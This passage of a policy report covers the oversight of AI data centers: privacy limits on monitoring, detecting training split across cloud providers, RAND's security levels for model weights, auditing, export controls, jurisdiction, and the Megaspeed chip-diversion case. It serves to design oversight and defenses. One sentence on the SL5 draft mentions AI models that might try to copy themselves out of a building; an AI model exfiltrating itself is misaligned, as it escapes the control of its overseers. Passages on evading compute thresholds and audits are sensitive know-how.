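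Her reasoning affects the five kinds of evidence very differently:

| Evidence | Does the argument reach it? | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and chip-hours | Probably not | Statutes may still protect customer records |
| Power and network patterns | Probably not, if the operator already collects them | A probe that the law requires looks more like a search |
| Declarations | Not for plain facts | A duty to judge the model's dangers could be different |
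| Signed hardware records | Probably not, if they contain only agreed facts | Some facts, such as the training data used, may themselves be confidential |
| Code and data | Yes, especially if the customer has encrypted them | A warrant against one customer is easier to defend than general access |

The second row is the least certain. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that police conducted a search when they used a thermal camera to measure the heat from a house. As Lu notes, the decision depended mainly on the special protection of the home, which a data center doesn't have. But using a government probe to infer a customer's computations from electricity use raises a similar question, and the answer may depend on how much the probe reveals.

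The Fourth Amendment argument seems the stronger of the two, although courts haven't settled how it applies to data in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption doesn't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. The forced-speech argument has less support. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and the court that issued the best-known ruling that encryption code is speech later withdrew it. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question.

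Both arguments lead to much the same standard. Providers can routinely report chip-hours and other measurements, but access to code and data should require a specific suspicion and a court order. Even a court order may achieve little if only the customer has the encryption key. Monitoring inference needs particular care because, as Ansari observes, checking individual queries intrudes on the privacy of a model's users as well as its developer.

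### Adding up the records of several providers

After its 60 days in Malaysia, the customer could move the partly trained model to a second provider and then to a third. If it rents 2,000 H100s from each for 60 days, each provider can truthfully report about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the model will have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but no provider will have seen it cross the threshold.

Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate at which customers use compute as well as the total, because a customer with enough chips to reach the threshold in a few months deserves attention even if it leaves before then. But a high rate shows only that a customer might be training a large model.

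To detect training split across providers, an authority would have to combine the providers' records for each ultimate parent, which requires chip models, hours and dates in a common format. Total chip-hours alone would still be misleading, because a company that runs chatbots at three providers could have the same total as one that trains a model at each of them in turn. The records should therefore include the probable type of work. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting split training depends on each provider classifying its own share correctly. If one of the three mistakes training for inference, the apparent total falls to 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

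Providers wouldn't have to share most of this information routinely. The authority could collect the parent company's name, the chip-hours, the dates and the type of work, and ask for more only when the combined total crosses the threshold. Signed records would help most at this point, since matching fingerprints would show that the second run continued the first. The total would still omit training on the customer's own machines, because no provider bills for it.

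## Securing the site and auditing compliance

The checks on customers, chips and workloads produce records, which the operator usually keeps. Spies may want to steal those records, and a dishonest operator may want to change them. A standard therefore needs security requirements, as well as audits in which an outsider checks whether the operator does what the standard requires.

### What needs protection, and from whom

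At the hypothetical Malaysian site, the most valuable files are probably the weights of the Japanese drug company's model. A thief doesn't have to wait for training to end, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let them resume after a breakdown. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints.

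The German software company may care more about its users' data. An attacker could rent a few chips in the same building and try to break out of their own virtual machine into the company's. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists such breakouts among the threats to shared hardware.

Chips need protection from tampering as well as theft. Administrators restart and update servers through small built-in controllers, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder who takes over this management system could compromise the whole cluster.

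The oversight records show who owns each customer, where the chips are and what they have been used for. A foreign intelligence service would like to read these records, but the operator has more reason to alter them, for example to hide the Thai customer's parent company in Shenzhen. Ordinary security standards treat the operator as the defender, but oversight must also protect the records from the operator. As an inexpensive safeguard, the operator can send the authority a cryptographic hash of each day's records, which would reveal any later change. The hash would not reveal information that was already false when the operator entered it.

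### RAND's five security levels

The security a site needs depends on who might attack it. The American research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and collected 38 ways to steal a model, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins. One method uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

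| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded halls, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defense |
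| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. A technician at a rental site with good SL2 security could still steal a customer's weights.

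The rising number of layers makes a large difference if the layers are independent. If each layer stops 90% of attacks, two layers let through 1 in 100, four let through 1 in 10,000, and eight let through 1 in 100 million. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, a thief can get past them by bribing that administrator.

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because model weights are large. If a model takes up 1 terabyte and the link out of the building carries 1 megabyte per second, copying the model takes

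10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 1 million seconds ≈ 12 days,

which gives guards time to notice. The difficulty is that customers need outgoing data too. A chatbot that sends 100,000 users 200 bytes of text per second each needs 20 megabytes per second, and at that speed the weights could leave in 14 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it.

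The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public evidence can't settle this because states rarely reveal successful thefts.

RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and an auditor would have trouble using them as either. SL3, for example, calls for a security team with generally more capacity than at SL2, which an auditor can't grade as pass or fail. The levels also concern only the theft of weights, so a site could reach SL4 while keeping false records about its customers.

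### From levels to standards

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level into testable requirements. The first draft is an overlay, a list of additions and changes to NIST's SP 800-53 catalog of security controls. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design. The aim is to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

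The draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Model weights stay in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network with no outside connections. Each enclave is in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The draft mentions AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the building but doesn't yet include measures specific to them.

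The Malaysian site couldn't meet this standard, because its customers connect over the internet. Its hardware would also be a problem. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial confidential computing isn't designed to withstand physical attacks, and that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's ordinary processor for part of their protection. This also weakens the signed hardware records an authority might rely on, because the operator houses the chips and has plenty of time to attack them.

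RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that companies can now build SL5 sites with proven technology. The newer claim covers only sites that run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. The design uses data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. RAND recommends the design for national security and emergency response. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim that the design would stop a determined state is still untested.

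For commercial data centers, SL3 is probably the more useful target. The program for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) listed a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on a framework for an AI data center security standard from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which was open for public comment until 25 September, is meant as groundwork for guidelines on the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a parallel project.

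The European standards body ETSI has published requirements for platforms that host AI applications, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The requirements cover the protection of models, datasets, training and inference.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods developers use to improve their models, and finds 44 ways to steal them. Some of these methods are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give them away in a short conversation. Data center security can do little to prevent that, so drafters should be wary of promising that a certified site keeps AI progress secret.

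### What existing certificates leave out

A commercial operator may already have several security certificates. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organization identifies its information security risks, chooses measures against them and reviews the results. The European EN 50600 series and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237, cover the data center itself, including its power supply, cooling, cabling and physical security. SOC 2 is technically a report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services that federal agencies use, and its requirements come from SP 800-53.

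None of these schemes was written so that a government could learn who is using AI chips. The table compares them with four duties of compute oversight. Its entries are inferred from each scheme's general purpose, so a drafter should check them against the full texts before relying on them.

| Scheme | Ownership checks on customers | Chip inventory | Workload records | Reporting to a compute authority |
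|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No | Partly: a list of assets, but no comparison with the manufacturer's records | Partly: security logs, but no totals of compute used | No |
| ISO/IEC 22237 and EN 50600 | No | No | No | No |
| SOC 2 | No | Partly, if the company's own controls include one | Partly: security logs | No |
| FedRAMP | No | Partly: a list of system components | Partly: security logs | No, though US agencies receive reports of security incidents |

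The "partly" entries could mislead a buyer. An operator can pass an audit of its asset list by keeping the list complete and up to date, even if it bought the chips from smugglers. Security logs show who logged in and when, but not whether someone used 2,000 chips for two months to train a model.

The certificates also have gaps in security itself. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common standards weren't designed for single-owner sites that train frontier models. Conventional defenses inspect traffic that enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, at speeds that may make inspection infeasible. Shutting down part of the cluster to investigate an intrusion can also waste a lot of expensive computing time.

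Still, the existing standards are a good foundation. RAND includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171 at SL3 and compliance with FedRAMP High, the program's strictest tier, at SL4. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends overlays on existing standards until there is a standard for AI data centers, and the same approach would suit oversight. An annex could add the four missing duties to a security audit, so that the operator wouldn't need a second audit. The auditor would need new skills, though, because someone trained to test firewalls may not know how to trace the ownership of a Cayman Islands holding company.

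### The Validated End User program

The United States designed the most detailed scheme so far for combining security and export control in a single approval. Its Validated End User program lets approved foreign buyers receive controlled goods without a separate license for every shipment, and a rule that took effect on 2 October 2024 opened it to data centers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at sites with advanced AI systems, and to reduce paperwork by checking the buyer once, in advance. In return for easier access to chips, operators had to accept security conditions, regular reporting and on-site reviews by US officials.

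In January 2025, BIS split the authorization into universal and national versions. Companies based in the United States or a close ally could use one universal authorization to build in many countries, while a national authorization covered a company's data centers in a particular country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that each version had its own security and access conditions. The universal authorization limited where holders could put their computing power, and the national one limited the number of chips for each country. The Singapore-owned operator of the hypothetical site would probably have needed a national authorization for Malaysia.

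The split gave more weight to a company's home country than to its conduct. An operator from Singapore could meet the same security requirements as an American one and still get fewer chips. BIS had a reason for this, since it can enforce conditions more easily against companies headquartered in friendly countries. But an operator has less incentive to invest in security if its nationality limits how many chips it can get.

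The new conditions were never really tested. The baseline security obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS announced eight months earlier that it wouldn't enforce the January 2025 rules, and its new rule on remote access formally ended the data center program in November 2026, as Katten reports. It isn't clear whether BIS ever authorized a data center under either version. The program is therefore useful as a model for drafting, but it provides no evidence of how well the inspections would have worked.

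During the 18 months in between, the rules were still on the books, but the government had promised not to enforce them. This gave operators too little certainty to decide whether to spend millions on security. The law firm Pillsbury writes that the promise left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule.

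A draft US rule briefly revived the idea of inspections in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, it would have given fast approval to shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose how they used them and admit US inspectors. For 200,000 chips or more in one country, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

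Offering chips in return for inspections still seems sensible because it gives operators a reason to apply. But their incentive to cooperate fades once the chips arrive, so the authority needs something it can still withhold, such as spare parts, software support or the next shipment.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a standard with an oversight annex exists and the Malaysian operator wants a certificate. The operator and the auditor first agree on the scope, which should include all 8,000 chips, the customer files, the billing system and the logs. To avoid awkward questions, the operator might prefer to leave out the chips it rents to the Singapore reseller, so the standard should fix a minimum scope. It should also cover the landlord, who controls physical access, or require a separate certificate for the building.

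The auditor needs accreditation from another body, which checks the auditor's competence and impartiality. For compute oversight, the audit team should include someone who understands AI clusters and someone who can trace company ownership. Thiergart and colleagues take their building requirements from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but they let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. That may be practical for a company protecting its own models, but it wouldn't be acceptable for a site that has to prove its compliance to a government.

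The auditor next reviews the operator's procedures, customer contracts, ownership files, chip register and incident reports for contradictions. If the register lists 8,000 chips but customers paid to use 8,300 at the same time, either the register or the billing is wrong. An auditor who finds this before the visit can ask about it on site.

During the visit, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and tests the controls. A random sample of the chips is enough, but the auditor should check the files of every large customer and sample only the small ones. The auditor can compare log entries from a few random days with the bills, the power readings and the visitor book.

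The auditor then grades the findings. A single customer file with an expired company document would be a minor finding. If the operator never asks resellers about their largest customers, that is a major finding, because a whole part of the system doesn't work. The operator must correct the problems by a deadline and supply evidence that it has done so. It should also explain the cause, since replacing one expired document doesn't prevent the next. The auditor shouldn't design the solution, or it will be judging its own work at the next audit.

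If the corrections are good enough, the operator receives a certificate that lists the site, the scope, the version of the standard and an expiry date. Management-system certificates commonly last three years, usually with a shorter surveillance audit each year. This schedule is slow for AI. Guo and Tomlinson argue that snapshot audits don't suit data centers where models and data keep changing, and they call for automated real-time logging. The operator of the Malaysian site could send monthly totals for each large customer, and a new hall, a new owner or a big new customer could trigger an extra visit.

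An operator that doesn't correct a serious problem should lose its certificate, and a public register would let chip sellers, lenders and customers see this at once. But the authority will hesitate to withdraw a certificate if doing so cuts off computing power to all the site's lawful customers. A more credible first step is a suspension that only stops the operator from taking on new large customers, which still hurts the operator but lets existing customers keep running their software.

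### Why audits miss things

The operator normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds too much may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and accreditation alone doesn't remove that pressure. It would be better for the authority to assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which all operators contribute. A second auditor could repeat a few audits each year without seeing the first one's results. Auditors should also be barred from selling consulting services to the sites they inspect. The obstacle is that few people are qualified to audit large AI clusters, and some of them will have worked for the operators.

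Who runs the scheme makes a difference too. RAND, in a separate report on compliance with AI security standards, outlines four possibilities:

- The government enforces standards on developers of high-risk models.
- The government authorizes developers whose systems it wants to use itself.
- An industry consortium certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, with the government contributing intelligence, technical expertise and help with standards.

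These models are for AI developers, but data centers would face similar choices. An industry consortium could start quickly and would know the technology, but it would depend on fees from the companies it certifies. Authorization for government use would not affect an operator that sells nothing to the government, such as the one in Malaysia. Only the first model seems strong enough for export control, because operators profit from the customers they are supposed to report. Self-regulation is more promising for protecting weights, because developers lose money when someone steals them.

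Advance notice is another weakness. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to show inspectors because the real ones had already gone to China. Unannounced visits make that harder, but a high-security site can't admit people who haven't been cleared. The authority could clear a pool of inspectors in advance and send any of them at a few hours' notice. Auditors can also concentrate on evidence that is hard to fake quickly. Inventing six months of logs that agree with the utility's power readings and the customers' payments takes much more work than tidying a server hall.

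Paper controls are procedures that exist in a manual but not in practice. The manual may require two people to approve every transfer of model weights, while one administrator knows both passwords. An auditor who reads the manual and interviews the security manager will find nothing wrong. Auditors can catch the problem by testing the control, for instance by asking one employee to attempt a transfer alone with a harmless file of the same size. RAND's security levels include break-in tests of buildings at SL3 and deliberate attempts to steal the weights at SL4.

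The same method would work for the oversight duties. The authority could set up a shell company with a hidden parent in a restricted country, try to rent 1,000 chips and see whether the operator asks who owns the company. Operators would complain about entrapment, and the authority would have to cancel the order before anyone lost money. But the authority would learn more about an operator's customer checks from a few such tests a year than from reviewing its files, even if they were well kept.

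## Which governments can regulate a data center abroad

An authority needs legal power over a data center, or over someone involved with it, to send in auditors or test the operator with a shell company. Eight governments have some connection with the hypothetical site. The building is in Malaysia, the chip owner is from Singapore, the chips are an American design, one broker is in Dubai, and the customers can be traced to Japan, Germany, Indonesia and China. Only Malaysia can send an inspector into the building without another government's consent, but the United States may have more influence over what happens inside.

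### Five grounds for a claim

States dispute each other's jurisdiction least when it is based on territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state may regulate conduct inside its borders, as well as conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside them. Malaysia can pass a law for the site, search it and order the landlord to cut the power. It has less control over the Dubai broker, which keeps its customer files abroad.

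A state may also regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Singapore can regulate the chip owner on this basis, but the operator is a Malaysian company, so Singapore would have to order the operator's parent to instruct it. If Amazon ran the same hall, the US government could give Amazon the same kind of order. China could also demand information from the Indonesian start-up's parent, and might learn more about the start-up's work than Malaysia knows.

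The United States claims authority over the H100s because of their origin. Its export rules still apply to a controlled chip after it is resold or moved, and since November 2026 they also restrict remote access for some customers. Other governments don't have to accept such claims. In 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Several European governments told the companies to honor their contracts, and the United States lifted the restrictions within months.

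China's foreign ministry called the recent US actions an abuse of export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls but expects companies to take them into account. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to follow US rules or not operate in the country, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. His reason was that anyone who wants to buy the chips has to comply.

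A country where a data center has users may also be able to regulate it. In October 2026, Singapore's parliament passed a law that requires a license for major cloud providers with average annual revenue of at least S$100 million (about US$78 million) from users in Singapore, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. Because the requirement depends on where the users are, it could apply to a provider whose machines are elsewhere. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the Malaysian site would earn about $140 million a year if customers rented every chip all the time. More than half of that would have to come from users in Singapore before the operator needed a license.

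Finally, a contract can give a seller rights that its government lacks. If the Singapore company agreed to let Nvidia inspect its chips, Nvidia could enter the Malaysian data hall even though a US official couldn't demand entry. Sellers can also act faster than governments. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the US government put the company on the Entity List.

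The table separates these claims from what each government could do at the site, assuming it has passed any domestic law it needs.

| Government | Main ground | Enter the building | Obtain records | Stop the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory | Yes | From the landlord and operator, but not easily from the Dubai broker | Yes, through the landlord |
| Singapore | Nationality of the chip owner | Only with Malaysia's consent | From the chip owner | Probably, by an order to the chip owner |
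| United States | Origin of the chips | Only with consent | As a condition of a license | Not directly, but it can block new chips |
| China | Nationality of the start-up's parent | Only with Malaysia's consent | From the parent | Only the start-up's work |
| Japan and Germany | Nationality of the renters | Only with Malaysia's consent | From the renters | Only the renters' work |

A state with authority over a data center can also have some responsibility for it. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract, proposes that where states have a duty to prevent activities in their territory from harming other states, they could meet it by regulating compute providers in proportion to the risk. How far such a duty extends to a customer's AI work is unsettled.

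### Where the machines are and who runs them

How useful territory is as a basis for regulating data centers depends on which countries have them. In a 2023 census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies to list their "cloud regions", groups of connected data centers near a city. They recorded which of five Nvidia chip models each region offered and interviewed ten experts to help interpret the results.

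The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 30 of those countries had any of the chips. The United States, China and 15 others offered the A100 or the newer H100, which are suitable for training large models. The researchers called these countries the "Compute North". Another 13, including Malaysia, offered only the V100 from 2017, which is better suited to running finished models. They called this group the "Compute South" and the rest of the world a "Compute Desert". Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

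The researchers argued that a country in the Compute North could require audits before training begins, while one in the Compute South could mainly control which finished systems run on its territory. A country in the Compute Desert has no AI chips in public clouds to regulate. The pattern roughly follows income. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's colocation capacity in megawatts in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

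The census doesn't show how many chips a region has, so a region with 50 counts as much as one with 50,000. None of the experts would or could give chip counts. The census also left out Google's own AI chips. Because it didn't count private clusters, even the 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned for ByteDance wouldn't change Malaysia's category.

A later edition covered nine providers, which account for over 70% of global spending on public cloud services, according to *The geography of AI compute* on the OECD's AI website. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that this edition counted 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips. American companies run 87 of those 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. By this count, the US government can claim authority over about two-thirds of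 the regions with AI chips, wherever they are, based on the nationality of the companies that run them.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure that second kind of reach. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries. They searched mainly with Perplexity, an AI search engine, but people checked every entry against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. Since few projects disclose their computing power, they used the money invested as a proxy.

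| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, if neither US nor Chinese | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

From these figures they estimated how much of the world's compute the United States could reach by law. They took 54% as the share on US soil and added the American-run part of the rest:

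0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76% result is quite uncertain. If American companies ran every project with an unknown operator, the formula would give 93%. The true share could also be lower than 76%, because Chinese data centers are underreported. The 54% figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, and the 775 projects include some that were not yet built.

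Another difficulty is that the definition of "operator" covers both companies that run the building and companies that provide cloud services. The list of default operators includes Equinix, a colocation company. An order to a colocation company could shut down a data hall, but the company couldn't name its tenants' customers. For some of the 48%, Washington could therefore use the operator to stop the computing but not to find out what it is for.

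Still, the study supports its main point that a government can pay for a data center at home and leave a foreign government with a claim over its operator. It also suggests that a foreign government could have a claim over more data centers through the origin of their chips than through the nationality of their operators, since every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the graphics chips used American designs.

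Both datasets are becoming outdated. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Washington think tank's index of government-backed projects, found more infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

### Orders that cross borders

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known American tool for obtaining data stored abroad. If a cloud provider is subject to US jurisdiction, a valid US warrant can require it to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in another country. Richardson and colleagues note that China has also passed laws that require its companies to give the government data they store abroad.

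The CLOUD Act would be little use at the Malaysian site unless the operator or its Singapore parent did enough business in the United States to come under US jurisdiction. If Amazon ran the hall, an investigator could use a warrant to get records on the Indonesian start-up. But warrants are issued for particular accounts in a criminal investigation, so a regulator couldn't use one to get a monthly list of every large customer. A warrant for records also wouldn't give anyone access to the building.

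Orders like these can put a provider in breach of another country's law. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court order normally isn't a sufficient basis for transferring personal data unless an international agreement supports it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order over such a conflict, but this procedure only covers conflicts with the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. If the conflict is with any other country's law, a judge may still weigh that law, but the provider can't count on it.

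Some oversight records raise this problem more than others. Data protection law covers information about people, so it would restrict the transfer of an owner's passport or home address. It would rarely cover records of a company's chip-hours, although trade secret law and confidentiality clauses might restrict their transfer.

A mutual legal assistance treaty lets one government ask another to use its legal powers to collect evidence. The United States and Malaysia have such a treaty, and Malaysia and Singapore both belong to a regional one. This process respects local law because local officials carry out the search, but it can take months or longer. By then, a customer may have finished training its model and left.

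Many countries also refuse to help unless the conduct would be a crime under their own law. Giving a Chinese company remote access to H100s may break US rules without being a crime in Malaysia. Lying about who is buying a server is easier to prosecute in several countries. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud in server purchases and carry prison terms of up to 20 years. A compute standard would make cooperation easier if countries agreed to punish false declarations about customers and chips, even if they disagreed about which customers to exclude.

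End-use visits don't involve the courts. US officials ask to see exported goods at the buyer's site, and they need the consent of both the buyer and the host government. But under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if the host government blocked a check for 60 days, the buyer could lose easy access to US goods. After another 60 days, BIS could start the process of adding the buyer to the Entity List.

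Export conditions are stronger because the buyer agrees to them before the chips arrive. A license can require customer checks, reports and visits that no US court could order in Malaysia. However, the operator's promise doesn't bind the Malaysian government, which could still prohibit some of the disclosures.

### Assurances from the Gulf

For very large exports, the United States has also sought commitments from governments. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, with a binding agreement that gave assurances to the US and UAE governments. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

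Each allowance is more than 150 times the 12 million TPP in the newer US rule on remote access, so the quality of the checks matters far more than it would at the Malaysian site. But the Commerce Department described the requirements only in general terms, and US law normally keeps the details of export licenses confidential. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how often the companies must report, whether US officials may count the chips, or who sees the customer list.

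Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because a published security plan would help a thief. A summary of the inspection rights, number of visits and results would be much less sensitive. Without one, other countries can't judge whether the assurances work well enough to copy.

State ownership complicates local inspection. At the Malaysian site, the host government can inspect a private company in which it presumably has no stake. Humain and G42 both have close ties to their governments, so a local regulator may have to report a breach by a company tied to its own government. In these cases, the United States has more reason to insist on its own inspectors and to deliver the chips in stages.

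### The Megaspeed case

No such agreement covered Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose subsidiary Speedmatrix ran chips in Johor. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls by diverting chips or giving Chinese companies access to them. They had disclosed no charges by 17 November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful". *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that the company has hired a US law firm to review its chip inventory and compliance.

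The three governments have been investigating different things:

| | United States | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2024 | February 2025 | Customs checks made public in November 2026 |
| Question | Did the company break US export controls? | Did companies make false declarations about server purchases? | Did anyone re-export chips unlawfully? |
| Publicly known result by late November 2026 | Restrictions based on a risk of diversion | Insufficient evidence against the former chief executive over the declarations; investigations of the company and six other people continue | No finding, and no company cleared |

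Singapore's police also concluded that the former chief executive had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They issued a warning, and she may not re-enter the country.

The first known joint step was a visit to Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, which the two governments describe differently. US agencies say they carried out an end-use check with Singaporean law enforcement, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes a voluntary check by BIS and says Singapore first learned then of the American interest in Megaspeed. Police interviewed the chief executive the same day. If both accounts are right, two friendly governments had investigated the same company for months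 without coordinating.

The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. They needed records from the supplier, Super Micro, in the United States, and from the countries where the servers arrived. The ministry says Super Micro gave only limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and repeatedly from September, but says it has received little.

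US agencies haven't publicly explained why. The State Department told The Straits Times that it had nothing to add, and the FBI didn't reply (*Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Prosecutors may have wanted to protect their own case against people associated with Super Micro who were arrested in March 2026, but this is speculation. In July 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Signing Of Memorandum Of Understanding* announced closer cooperation with the FBI on online scams, cyber-enabled fraud and money laundering, but didn't list chip diversion.

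Malaysia, where the servers had arrived, was even less involved. On 10 November 2026, Johari said that Speedmatrix wasn't under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from a foreign authority. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, according to The Straits Times. Singapore says it sought information from destination countries as well. Both accounts could be true if the police asked informally, but an informal request evidently wasn't enough to start a Malaysian investigation.

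The Malaysian government's statements also leave some doubt about what it knows. On 12 November, Johari said that people had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). The following week, he said he had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had done so.

The United States then acted alone. On 23 November it moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, the notice cites a significant risk of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. A finding of risk needs less evidence than a criminal conviction. One of the seven, the Malaysian company MSFusion, denies any ownership link with Megaspeed. Tan reports that Megaspeed listed MSFusion as a wholly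 owned subsidiary in 2024, and that company filings showed a Cayman Islands shareholder by 2026.

The United States could cut off Megaspeed's supplies alone, but finding out where the chips went and who used them requires records held in three countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He confirmed that the United States had not provided all the information Singapore had asked for. Giving the United States access to Singapore would not solve that problem alone, so the mechanism should also set a deadline for each side to answer the other's requests. It should also include Malaysia.

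### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia has had few records to share because it requires no license to import AI chips, and its July 2025 rule covers only US-origin chips that leave or pass through the country. The law that Johari announced on 12 November 2026 would require data centers to report their location, operator, electricity use and number of imported GPUs. Tan adds the identities of "hyperscale customers", the largest cloud companies.

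At the hypothetical site, the government would learn about the 8,000 H100s and the Malaysian operator. It might not learn about the start-up with 800 chips, since a start-up is not a hyperscale customer. Johari has said that the ministry will collect customer information under the new requirements, but the public descriptions don't give a size above which operators must name a customer or its ultimate parent. Without such a threshold, the government could miss the customers that matter most for the US rule.

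According to The Straits Times, operators will have to declare only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. This limits paperwork, but it makes a Malaysian law depend on a list that the US government can change at any time. The register would also omit chips outside the US controls, making it incomplete for a safety regulator, who cares about computing power wherever the chips come from.

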